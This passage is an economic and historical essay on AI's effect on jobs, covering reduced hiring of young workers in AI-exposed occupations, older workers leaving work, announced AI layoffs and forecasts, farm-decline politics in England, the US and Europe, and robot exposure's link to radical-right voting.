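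Imports are also an imperfect guide to AI. They hurt particular industries clustered in certain places, and young people could take jobs outside manufacturing, just as young women in the 1920s and 1930s could become secretaries. AI could reduce hiring in some of the office and service jobs they turned to. Its effects might also spread over many more places, so fewer towns would go into long decline, but workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to.

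In both cases, young people found other work much more easily than the people who already held the jobs. Adão and colleagues similarly found that nearly all of the eventual growth in computer-intensive occupations came from younger men.

### Whether institutions will slow AI down

All of this matters only if firms adopt AI quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that firms will change as fast as the technology does. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organizations can adapt than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops this argument and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

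A firm may have a system that can process invoices and still need years to rewrite its procedures, decide who answers for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the change. In Levy Yeyati's model, such delays are a reason to expect a low κ, but they don't show how many jobs AI will eventually take.

AT&T's history supports this view. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why the company took nearly a century to automate call switching, although inventors had a machine for it in the 1880s. They found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on the operators, so AT&T could not replace them without changing much else. But AT&T may have been unusually slow because it served 79 percent of American telephones by the early 1930s and had little reason to fear losing customers to a faster rival.

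Other firms have reorganized much more quickly. Levy Yeyati's example is Henry Ford, who rebuilt his Highland Park factory around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914. Output per worker tripled within 18 months. So many workers quit that yearly turnover reached 370 percent, and Ford responded by more than doubling wages. Levy Yeyati sees a possible modern equivalent in Project Prometheus, a start-up led by Jeff Bezos and Vikram Bajaj. In early 2026 it was planning to raise tens of billions of dollars for a holding company that would target industrial firms disrupted by AI. An investor who buys a company to rebuild it around AI does not have to wait for the existing managers to decide to do so.

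More than 200 economists, technologists and AI researchers have signed "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI could change work much faster than earlier industrial shifts did, according to HR Brew's *Get a move on! Economist and AI developers warn AI is moving too fast*.

A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis traces much of the disagreement over AI and jobs to two questions: how quickly AI will become useful at work, given the obstacles to adopting it, and how quickly the economy will create new jobs. The people it calls "alarmed", including the AI executives Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years. Those it calls "patient", including Kapoor and Narayanan, expect this to take more than ten years because of AI's unreliability in unusual cases and resistance inside organizations.

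Job losses spread over more than ten years could still outpace retirements. If firms took 20 years to go from cutting 10 percent to cutting 90 percent of the jobs that AI eventually replaced in an occupation, losses at their peak would be about twice as large as retirements. Whether workers had to leave in mid-career would then depend on whether they could still move to other jobs. Training programs, licensing rules and employers' hiring habits could hinder those moves because they also take time to change.

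## Who has lost work to AI so far

By mid-2026, job losses to AI across the US economy had not outpaced retirement and ordinary job changes. The clearest decline was in hiring people in their early twenties for jobs exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to language models and divided them into fifths.

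Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent, so that group as a whole had no net job loss for retirements to offset. Some occupations in the group may still have shrunk. Firms that stay in business for five years also tend to grow faster than the economy as a whole.

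### Fewer hires in their early twenties

From 2022 to 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022, but they had 89. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors put this shortfall at 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

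Few of these young people were laid off. Young workers left their employers less often after 2022 than before, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Exposed occupations differed from others in how many young people they hired. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 had been between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, so the decline in employment is mostly a difference between one set of young people and the set that followed it. If AI caused the decline, the missing hires count as displacement, even though few of them lost a job.

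Young people's employment fell most in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on whether people use Claude to complete a task for them or to help them do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the use of Claude to complete tasks. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. Occupations where people mostly used Claude as a helper had no such decline. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that AI replaces the formal knowledge graduates bring from their courses more easily than the knowledge people pick up on the job.

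Firms that adopt AI also seem to hire fewer juniors. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then began to fall at the adopters in early 2023. Six quarters later it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Here too the junior decline came from slower hiring, and juniors at the adopters became less likely to leave.

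The decline in hiring began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, but their data can't test this. If they are right, and employers overestimated what AI would do, some of the lost hiring could come back.

### How much of the decline AI explains

Jobs exposed to AI were already weakening before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used state unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation was claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, that chance began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that people who graduated from 2021 onward took exposed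 jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that opened before ChatGPT's release. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs did take longer than their peers to find them, whereas earlier graduates entering such jobs had found them faster than their peers. But graduates who went into high-paying jobs also took longer, so the problem may have been a weak market for graduates in general.

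Brynjolfsson and his coauthors see the same early decline in their own data but interpret it differently. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic relative to other occupations, then fell back to about its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The end of a boom would explain the decline only to that point, but the gap widened by about 17 more points by mid-2026, while interest rates steadied and then fell. Frank and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance records are also a poor guide to entrants, because people who have never had a job often can't claim benefits.

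Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs are more likely to need a degree, and graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, graduates' difficulties are partly an effect of AI, and the adjustment removes too much. The two figures are best read as a range.

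Remote work is another possible cause, because firms may be less willing to train beginners who are rarely in the office. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors repeated the analysis on payroll data, the link remained. They suspect the difference in data explains the disagreement.

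The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's clients, which are larger than the typical firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration. There is therefore strong evidence that entry-level hiring fell in white-collar industries, but not that the 19 percent figure applies to the whole economy.

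### Older workers who stop working

Older workers may also be losing work to AI. For *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, Sanzenbacher (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate. The survey interviews many of the same people a year apart, so he could see which workers aged 55 and over had stopped working in between.

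Before ChatGPT, older workers in jobs more exposed to AI had longer careers, partly because those jobs are less physical and pay more. One standard deviation more exposure lowered the chance of stopping work within a year by 0.55 percentage points. Since ChatGPT's release, that chance has risen by 0.50 points relative to less exposed jobs, erasing almost all of the advantage. Sanzenbacher's model predicts that the chance rises from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers, and from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters, whose work is much less exposed.

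A little over half of the increase was in people who were unemployed and still looking for work. The number who said they had retired hardly changed. This looks more like job loss than voluntary early retirement. Sanzenbacher warns that other events, such as federal cuts to research funding, could have contributed if they hit exposed jobs especially hard. Growth in AI start-ups might also be hiding some of the damage.

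Older workers could be leaving work more often even though the payroll data show no gap for experienced workers, because the effect is small. Sanzenbacher's estimate of half a point a year adds up to less than 2 points between late 2022 and mid-2026 for occupations one standard deviation apart, and about 3.5 points for those two standard deviations apart. The payroll estimate for workers aged 50 and over is a shortfall of 0.9 points, with a margin of error of almost 6 points either way, so it could easily miss an effect of that size.

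The studies also measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many people of each age were on the payroll, so if a 60-year-old lost her job and the firm hired a 52-year-old, the total for workers over 50 stayed the same. Sanzenbacher would have recorded that the 60-year-old stopped working. His survey also covers people whose employers closed, while the payroll sample includes only firms that survived. The rate at which workers leave a firm includes those who go straight to another job, so it can fall because fewer people are changing jobs, even if more of those who leave end up unemployed.

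Other evidence suggests some mid-career losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported on Goldman Sachs research into people who had lost such jobs, which found that workers aged 35 and over fared worst. Finding a new job took about five weeks longer, and the new job was often exposed to AI too.

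### What employers say when they cut jobs

The national unemployment rate shows little sign of mass displacement. It fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 because people left the labor force, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The number of jobs dropped by 6,000 that month, and the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Some people may have given up looking for work, as Levy Yeyati's model predicts when displacement is fast, but retirement and lower immigration could also explain the smaller labor force.

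Employers blame AI for many job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced cuts and records the reasons employers give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28 percent of that month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The total since 2023 is 214,218.

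The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 are running at about 6 percent of the yearly job losses that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted for 2023 to 2025, though the two sources count differently. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026) found that announced cuts of all kinds were 41 percent lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect, because nobody checks them. An executive who wants to cut costs may find it more flattering to cite AI than falling sales or past overhiring. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labor at Georgia State University, told Newsweek that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives want to make to please shareholders (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

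The monthly figures also vary too much to track a technology that spreads gradually. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), but for only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can determine a month's total.

Some announced cuts will never become layoffs. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble has said it will shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI as one of the reasons. If those workers leave at 11.1 percent a year, the rate that government figures imply for a typical occupation, four years without hiring would shrink that workforce by more than a third with no layoffs.

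Challenger's count also leaves out jobs that employers stop filling, because employers don't announce them. This is how young people have lost work so far, so the count could overstate AI's role in layoffs and still miss most of the displacement.

### Forecasts of layoffs after 2027

In their outlook for 2027, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that employers would go on hiring and firing few people through that year, "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years", as Cameron reported. They added that the full effects might not be visible until a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported the bank's finding that companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for downturns.

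The one-in-11 estimate is based on how past productivity gains affected jobs. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language article on the bank's October report, reports that each 1 percent rise in productivity from new technology has pushed up to 0.6 percent of workers out of their jobs. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent, and 15 times 0.6 gives 9 percent of workers, or about one in 11. Many would soon find other work. The estimate depends on AI delivering the full 15 percent and displacing workers at the same rate as earlier technologies.

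How quickly those workers would leave matters as much as the total. Goldman also looked at 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. On average, they lost about 25 percent of their jobs within five years of the shock, or about 5 percent a year. That is twice the rate at which workers retire in the million-worker example. Goldman chose these occupations because their losses were so large, so it treats this rate as close to the worst case.

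The losses in those occupations came mostly from people leaving or losing jobs. The yearly departure rate rose by 3.8 points on average, while the hiring rate fell by only 0.7. Payroll evidence suggests that AI has so far had the opposite effect, mostly reducing hiring. Perhaps employers will treat this technology differently, or perhaps they have begun with the easiest step, not hiring, and will turn to layoffs when profits fall. Some skeptics doubt that a wave of layoffs is coming, arguing that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

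Another forecast is that the burden will shift from young workers to older ones. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models a firm in which AI first takes over the routine work that juniors did. As AI improves, juniors using it can do more of the work that once required senior staff, at about a third of the cost. In her main scenario, the number of juniors that firms need stops falling in 2027, and juniors' share of the workforce rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035. If she is right, many of those who lose out in the 2030s will be in mid-career. Her model relies on an assumption about how fast AI learns to do senior work, which nobody has measured.

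### Where the young people have gone

So far, AI has affected employment mostly by reducing the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to it. Farming also declined mostly because fewer young people entered it, but farmers' children had growing occupations to enter. It is not clear which occupations are taking in the young people whom employers are no longer hiring for exposed jobs.

At the firms in the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations has not fully made up for the jobs young workers lost in more exposed ones. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, so an 11 percent fall there removed about 6 percent of the age group's jobs. Less exposed occupations added back jobs equal to about 4 percent of the group's original total, leaving it with 2 percent fewer jobs, while every older group gained. Young workers did not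 move into less exposed work noticeably faster than others. Employment in those occupations grew by 5 to 16 percent in each age group, with no clear pattern by age.

Across the economy, a few industries are adding jobs. In November 2026 health care gained 17,000, manufacturing 13,000 and construction 8,000, and Rainey credits investment in AI for some of the growth in manufacturing. Some young people may be taking these jobs, or working for small and new firms that ADP's data cover poorly. But a graduate who planned to be an accountant can't become a nurse or an electrician without more training.

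Catrinescu cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that 5.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, and 42 percent were underemployed, meaning that they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. She also cites data from the job site Indeed, where advertisements for entry-level jobs fell 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026 while those for senior jobs rose 14.7 percent. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group.

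AI may not be the main reason young people are struggling to find work. The OECD concluded that language models' role in their difficulties "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank blames a cooling economy for the weakness in the euro area. American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates from that year's class, after planning a cut the previous fall. If hiring recovers with the economy, many of the young people who have lost out may still find the careers they wanted, but a few years late.

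None of these studies follows the people who were not hired. Payroll records begin when someone gets a job, and Frank and colleagues had to leave out graduates whose profiles showed no job within three years.

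## Farm politics in slow and fast declines

The history of farming suggests that an occupation can shrink slowly and still produce political conflict, even though people whom employers never hire are hard to organize. Farm laborers rioted across England in 1830, American farmers helped to found a new party in the 1890s, and tens of thousands of European farmers demonstrated in Brussels in 1971. Of these three groups, only the English laborers had lost work to a particular machine.

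### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing means beating harvested grain to loosen it from its husks. English laborers did this by hand in barns through the winter, and it could provide as much as half their income for the season. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers began buying them faster after 1810. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and ten times as much with a water-powered one.

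The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. They took their name from "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on threatening letters to farmers. Rioters set fires, attacked officials and, in the second half of 1830 alone, attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them.

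A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium may also have caused the riots. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes to find out how much the machines mattered. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one and added the machines listed in official farming surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

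That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or if some other difference between parishes explained both the machines and the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and in Britain it was harder to grow on heavy clay, so farmers on clay had less use for a machine. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had seen no more or less unrest than others. If they then had fewer riots, the likely reason is that they had fewer machines.

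By this method, each extra machine that a parish had because of its soil led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots from 1830 to 1832. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 10, and even the central figure looks too high as an average. At 6.4 riots each, the roughly 600 recorded machines would have caused about 3,800 riots, but the parishes had only about 3,000. A simple comparison of parishes gives less than half a riot per machine, which is probably too low, because most machines do not appear in printed sources. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them. The evidence that machines caused unrest is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much unrest they caused.

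The link between machines and riots was weaker where laborers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centers, and in the nearer half the link was only a third as strong. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people in a worsening situation can leave ("exit") or protest ("voice"). The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These results are only suggestive because they rest on simple correlations, as the soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

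Caprettini and Voth describe the loss of threshing work as large and rapid, but by their own dates the machines had been spreading in earnest for 20 years before the riots. At that pace, retirement alone could have absorbed the loss of half the jobs in the million-worker example. The loss was sudden only locally. When a farmer bought a machine, the winter work in his barns ended that season, much as a telephone exchange switched to dial in minutes while the country took decades. Laborers also kept their summer work. In 1834 winter unemployment was 7.6 percent in parishes with machines and 5.5 percent in the others, while summer unemployment was about the same in both. The grievance built up over two decades and turned into riots in a year with a bad harvest.

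Few of the laborers could vote, and they won no compensation, but they may have slowed the technology. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The published article's conclusions do not include this finding, so it deserves less weight than the study's other findings.

### American farmers who still had their farms

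Farming was growing when the People's Party ran its first candidate for president in 1892. In the *Agriculture* chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*, Olmstead reports that the farm population rose from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910. Farming still employed 43 percent of workers in 1890.

The party grew out of a series of farmers' movements that began with the Grange in 1867, and its supporters called themselves Populists. At Omaha on July 4, 1892, they called for the government to own the railroads, the telegraph and the telephone companies, and for money backed by silver as well as gold. Klein, Persson and Sharp (2023), in *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization*, report that the party's candidate, James B. Weaver, won 8.5 percent of the national vote. He won 52 percent in Idaho and 49 percent in North Dakota, two of the newest western states.

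Farmers complained about prices, debt and railroads. Prices in general fell by half or more in the late nineteenth century, while debts stayed the same in dollars. A farmer who owed $1,000 could clear the debt with 1,000 bushels of wheat at a dollar a bushel, but needed 2,000 at 50 cents. The Populists hoped that silver money would push prices back up.

Economic historians have long doubted that farmers were getting poorer, because the things farmers bought became cheaper along with their crops. In a survey published in 1995, 22 percent of the economists in the Economic History Association agreed that the Midwestern protest was a response to farmers' worsening economic position, and 52 percent disagreed. Lenders also foreclosed on few farms. One explanation for the protest is that most farmers knew someone who had lost a farm and feared that they would be next.

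Klein and his coauthors think the railroad complaint had a real economic basis. They compared estimates of the lowest cost of shipping farm goods from each county to New York and to Chicago with the county's vote for Weaver. Within the same state, twice the shipping cost to New York was associated with about 14 points more support for him, and twice the cost to Chicago with about 8 points more. Wheat in the Dakotas sold at the farm for as much as 30 percent less than in New York State, and local newspapers printed the prices in the big markets, so farmers could see the gap every week.

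These are associations, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. Their cost estimates use the same rate per mile on every railroad, so they measure how far a county was from cheap transport and can't show whether a railroad overcharged its customers. Lower shipping costs had opened the western frontier to wheat farming. The argument is that farmers there thought the remaining gap in shipping costs was unfair, whether or not they were poorer than before.

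Eastern farmers also had reason to complain, because cheap western grain lowered the price of their own. But they lived near large cities, so they could switch to vegetables, milk or poultry, or take other jobs. Frontier farmers could do neither, and they protested. Klein and his coauthors draw the same distinction between exit and voice that Caprettini and Voth draw for England, but do not test it directly. Party politics also mattered. In Iowa, both major parties took up farmers' demands, which left a third party little to offer.

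None of these grievances was about losing work. The Populists wanted to go on farming, on better terms.

### From protest to price support

In 1896 the Populists backed the Democratic candidate, and their party soon faded. Much of what farmers gained came later, through other organizations. The first Farm Bureau, a local farmers' association, opened in New York State in 1911. Congress set up twelve banks in 1916 to lend against farmland. A national federation of Farm Bureaus formed in 1920, and two years later Congress exempted farmers' cooperatives from the antitrust laws.

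The government began large-scale farm support with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to produce less so that prices would rise. It did so because farmers' incomes had collapsed, and before their numbers had fallen much. About 22 percent of American workers were then in farming. Despite the collapse in crop prices after 1920 and then the Depression, the number of people living on farms stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million from 1910 to 1940. From 1931 to 1933, when city jobs were scarce, 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

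The mass departure from farms came later, when more than 15 million people left between 1945 and 1960, by Olmstead's count. No new national farm party appeared in those years. City jobs were plentiful, and farmers who stayed already had price supports. But the lack of protest at the polls does not show that people left willingly, since many were tenants and sharecroppers in the South, where most Black citizens could not vote.

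### The Mansholt Plan

Western Europe subsidized its farmers too. In the 1960s the European Economic Community, a six-country forerunner of the European Union, guaranteed farmers a minimum price for their main products. Spending to support markets tripled from about $500 million in 1960 to about $1.5 billion in 1967. Farmers produced more butter, wheat and sugar than people would buy at the guaranteed prices, and their incomes still lagged behind those of other workers.

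Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch vice-president of the European Commission responsible for farming, wanted far fewer farmers on much larger farms. The Commission's *Memorandum on agricultural reform in the European Economic Community* (1968), usually known as the Mansholt Plan, set out how to achieve this by 1980.

The number of working farmers had already fallen from 18 million in 1950 to 14.5 million in 1958, according to *Reform of the CAP*, published by the CVCE, a Luxembourg center for the study of European integration. Another 4.5 million people had left since then, a decline of about 3 percent a year. Under the plan, the farm workforce would fall from 10 million in 1970 to 5 million in 1980, or nearly 7 percent a year, more than twice as fast.

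Retirement could have covered more of the decline than that pace suggests, because Europe's farmers were old. Half of the people running farms were over 57 in 1968, so by 1980 they would be over 69. If all of them had retired and nobody had taken over their farms, the number of people running farms would have halved without anyone leaving in mid-career. The 5 million also included family members and hired workers, who may have been younger.

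The Commission planned to speed up that turnover with payments. Farmers aged 55 or over would get a yearly allowance, rising from 660 units of account at 55 to 1,000 at 60, if they stopped farming and released their land. Landowners of any age who gave up farming would get a grant worth about eight times the yearly rent of their land. The Commission also proposed grants to keep farm children in school, retraining for adults, and creating about 80,000 industrial jobs a year in farming regions. It expected the economy to absorb the people who left as long as growth did not fall below 3 percent.

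Nobody would have to leave farming, but from 1975 governments were to give aid almost exclusively to large farms, meaning at least 80 hectares for a grain farm and at least 40 cows for a dairy. The average farm had 11 hectares, and more than 80 percent of dairy farmers had ten cows or fewer. A 45-year-old with ten cows could stay, but on a farm that governments no longer meant to help. In regions without industry, he would have had to move far away to find other work, which the European Commission acknowledged was generally possible only for the young.

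Farmers were angry before the plan. The Commission wrote that a "feeling of despair" had already gripped many of them after a decade in which their numbers had fallen at the slower pace and their incomes had lagged. It warned that the strain was becoming political. On March 23, 1971, nearly 100,000 farmers demonstrated in Brussels, by CVCE's count. Newsom's news agency report from that week, *French farmers resist Mansholt's plan*, put the number at 80,000. One person died, 140 were injured, and the demonstrators did a great deal of damage.

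Unions of hired farm workers, by contrast, welcomed the plan, as Seidel notes in *Taking Farmers off Welfare*. Larger and better-financed farms might pay their workers more, but the same change could force owners of small farms to give up a family business.

In April 1972 the member governments adopted three directives. One helped farmers modernize, another paid them to give up farming and release their land, including through early retirement, and the third paid for advice and training. Governments have also used early retirement for miners and dockworkers. Seidel calls the directives a watered-down version of the plan, unlikely to bring about the change the Commission wanted. According to the Penguin Companion to EU's *Mansholt Plan*, agriculture ministers were set on defending established farm interests.

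Both guaranteed prices and the conflict continued. *A history of agricultural policy reform*, by the British farmers' union (NFU), says that little changed in practice and that price support led to the large surpluses of the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a research project that searched the archives of governments and farm groups concluded that the farm groups prevented serious reform for 25 years, until 1992. National farmers' unions lobbied their own ministers, and COPA, the federation they had founded in 1958, lobbied the Commission. As late as 2010, French President Nicolas Sarkozy called for a return to supporting farmers through prices.

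The subsidies also slowed the decline that had prompted them. The Commission complained that high guaranteed prices encouraged marginal farms to stay in business. Older farmers could carry on until they retired, at the expense of taxpayers and shoppers.

### What speed leaves unexplained

The three conflicts began at very different rates of decline.

| | England, 1830 | United States, 1892–1933 | European Community, 1968–1972 |
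|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | About 20 years of faster adoption, but sudden in each barn | Farm population grew until 1910, then held steady | Workforce falling about 3% a year, with a plan for nearly 7% |
| Other work for the young | Better near manufacturing towns | Better near eastern cities, scarce on the frontier and in the Depression | Often far away in industrial regions |
| Organization | No party or union, and few voters | Farmers' alliances and a party, later the Farm Bureau | National unions and COPA |
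| Outcome | Repression, and perhaps slower adoption of machines | Farm credit and price support | Guaranteed prices kept, early retirement added |

Conflict did not rise and fall with the pace of job loss. American farmers helped to found a party while their numbers were growing, and no new party appeared in the 1950s, when they were leaving farming fastest. European farmers were angry before anyone proposed to speed up the decline in their numbers, although the proposal probably led more of them to protest.

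Slow decline still caused conflict because avoiding layoffs does little for the incomes of farmers who stay. A 45-year-old's earnings may fall behind those of people in other work for 20 years, and he has invested too much in his farm to leave easily. His children's departure can leave him more isolated. In the English parishes near manufacturing towns, the chance to leave probably reduced unrest. In Europe, the young left the poorest regions first, and the older farmers who stayed had few alternatives and strong unions.

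Organization had a large effect on what protesters won. English laborers without votes or unions faced the army. American and European farmers owned businesses, voted and built organizations that lasted for decades, and governments responded with subsidies. The subsidies gave the organizations something to defend, and the conflict continued long after most people had left farming. In 1968 farmers were still 16 percent of the population in the European Community's six countries, according to Time magazine, which called them politically powerful.

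Three episodes can't show how often slow decline leads to conflict, especially since historians study these because people protested. They do show that conflict can occur without layoffs. If AI shrank office work mostly through attrition, the remaining workers might still protest over poor prospects for promotion or pay that lagged behind pay in other jobs. They would probably find it harder than farmers did to win lasting subsidies, because they have no land to defend and do not dominate whole districts.

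Faster losses would probably add to the pressure, especially in places with little other work close by.

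## How automation and import competition changed votes

Farmers could press governments through their own unions and associations. Factory and office workers who have lost out to machines or imports since the 1990s have been less likely to have such organizations, so researchers have looked for their reaction in election results. Most of this research compares people who were more or less exposed to industrial robots, computers or Chinese imports. Very little of it follows people who lost their jobs.

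### From a lost job to a vote

Losing work, or expecting to, changes a person's vote only through a series of steps. Their income or prospects get worse, and they may also lose status, feeling that people like them count for less than they used to. They then blame someone, and a party has to offer an explanation and a remedy that fit the blame. If any step fails, the person may vote as before or not vote at all.

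A car-plant welder who loses his job to a robot and moves to lower-paid warehouse work loses both income and the standing of a skilled trade. He could blame his employer, the government, foreign competitors or immigrants. If the only party talking about lost factory jobs blames imports and immigration, he may vote for it even though he lost his job to automation.

Using surveys from Western Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) found in *We Were the Robots* that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to say that their household income was too low. They more often expected to be unemployed within a year. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. Feeling unable to influence politics could lead people to stay home on election day as easily as to cast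 a protest vote.

Status can fall even when income does not. If a clerk's pay rises by 5 percent while most other people's rises by 20 percent, the clerk has moved down the pay ranking. In *Who Is Left Behind?*, Ciccolini measured this kind of loss for social classes in 23 elections across Western Europe. He found that populist radical-right parties, which are nationalist and oppose immigration, did better among the classes that were falling behind.

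### Measuring exposure from a region's old industries

Nobody counts the robots in each town. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts them by country and industry, so researchers estimate the local figure with what economists call a shift-share method:

**robot exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs before robots spread × robots added per worker in that industry nationwide)**

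Suppose carmakers add 50 robots per 1,000 workers and food companies add two. A region with 20 percent of its workers in cars and 5 percent in food has an exposure of 0.20 × 50 + 0.05 × 2, or 10.1 robots per 1,000 workers. A region with 2 percent in cars and 20 percent in food has an exposure of 1.4. Researchers check whether a party gained more votes in the first region than in the second. Exposure here estimates how many machines were installed, not what a technology could do.

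Firms buy more robots when business is good, and a strong economy may help established parties, which would hide some of automation's effect on votes. So researchers replace a country's own robot purchases with purchases by the same industries in other countries, which local politics is unlikely to influence.

The main weakness is that this replacement leaves the old industry mix in place. Regions that made cars in 1990 may also have had stronger unions, fewer graduates or a different political tradition. If those regions would have moved to the right anyway, the estimated effect of robots wrongly includes that shift. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

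### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli and colleagues applied this method to 83 parliamentary elections in 14 countries between the early 1990s and 2016, comparing districts only with others in the same country and election. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, which is large for parties that averaged 5.7 percent. Measuring exposure with each country's own robot purchases instead of other countries' gave an estimate of about 0.8 points.

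Anelli and his coauthors also estimated exposure for about 98,000 people in the European Social Survey. They used age, sex, education and region to predict which job each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, then combined the risk of automation in those jobs with the speed at which the person's country was installing robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because a car worker who lost his job and now cleans a restaurant would appear to be safe from robots.

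One standard deviation more exposure on this measure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the researchers used workers' own views of how new technology affected jobs instead of outside estimates of each job's risk. Because people in the same region have different scores, the researchers could control for each region's political traditions and trends, which addresses the main weakness of the regional method. These controls lowered the 2.8-point estimate only to about 2.6.

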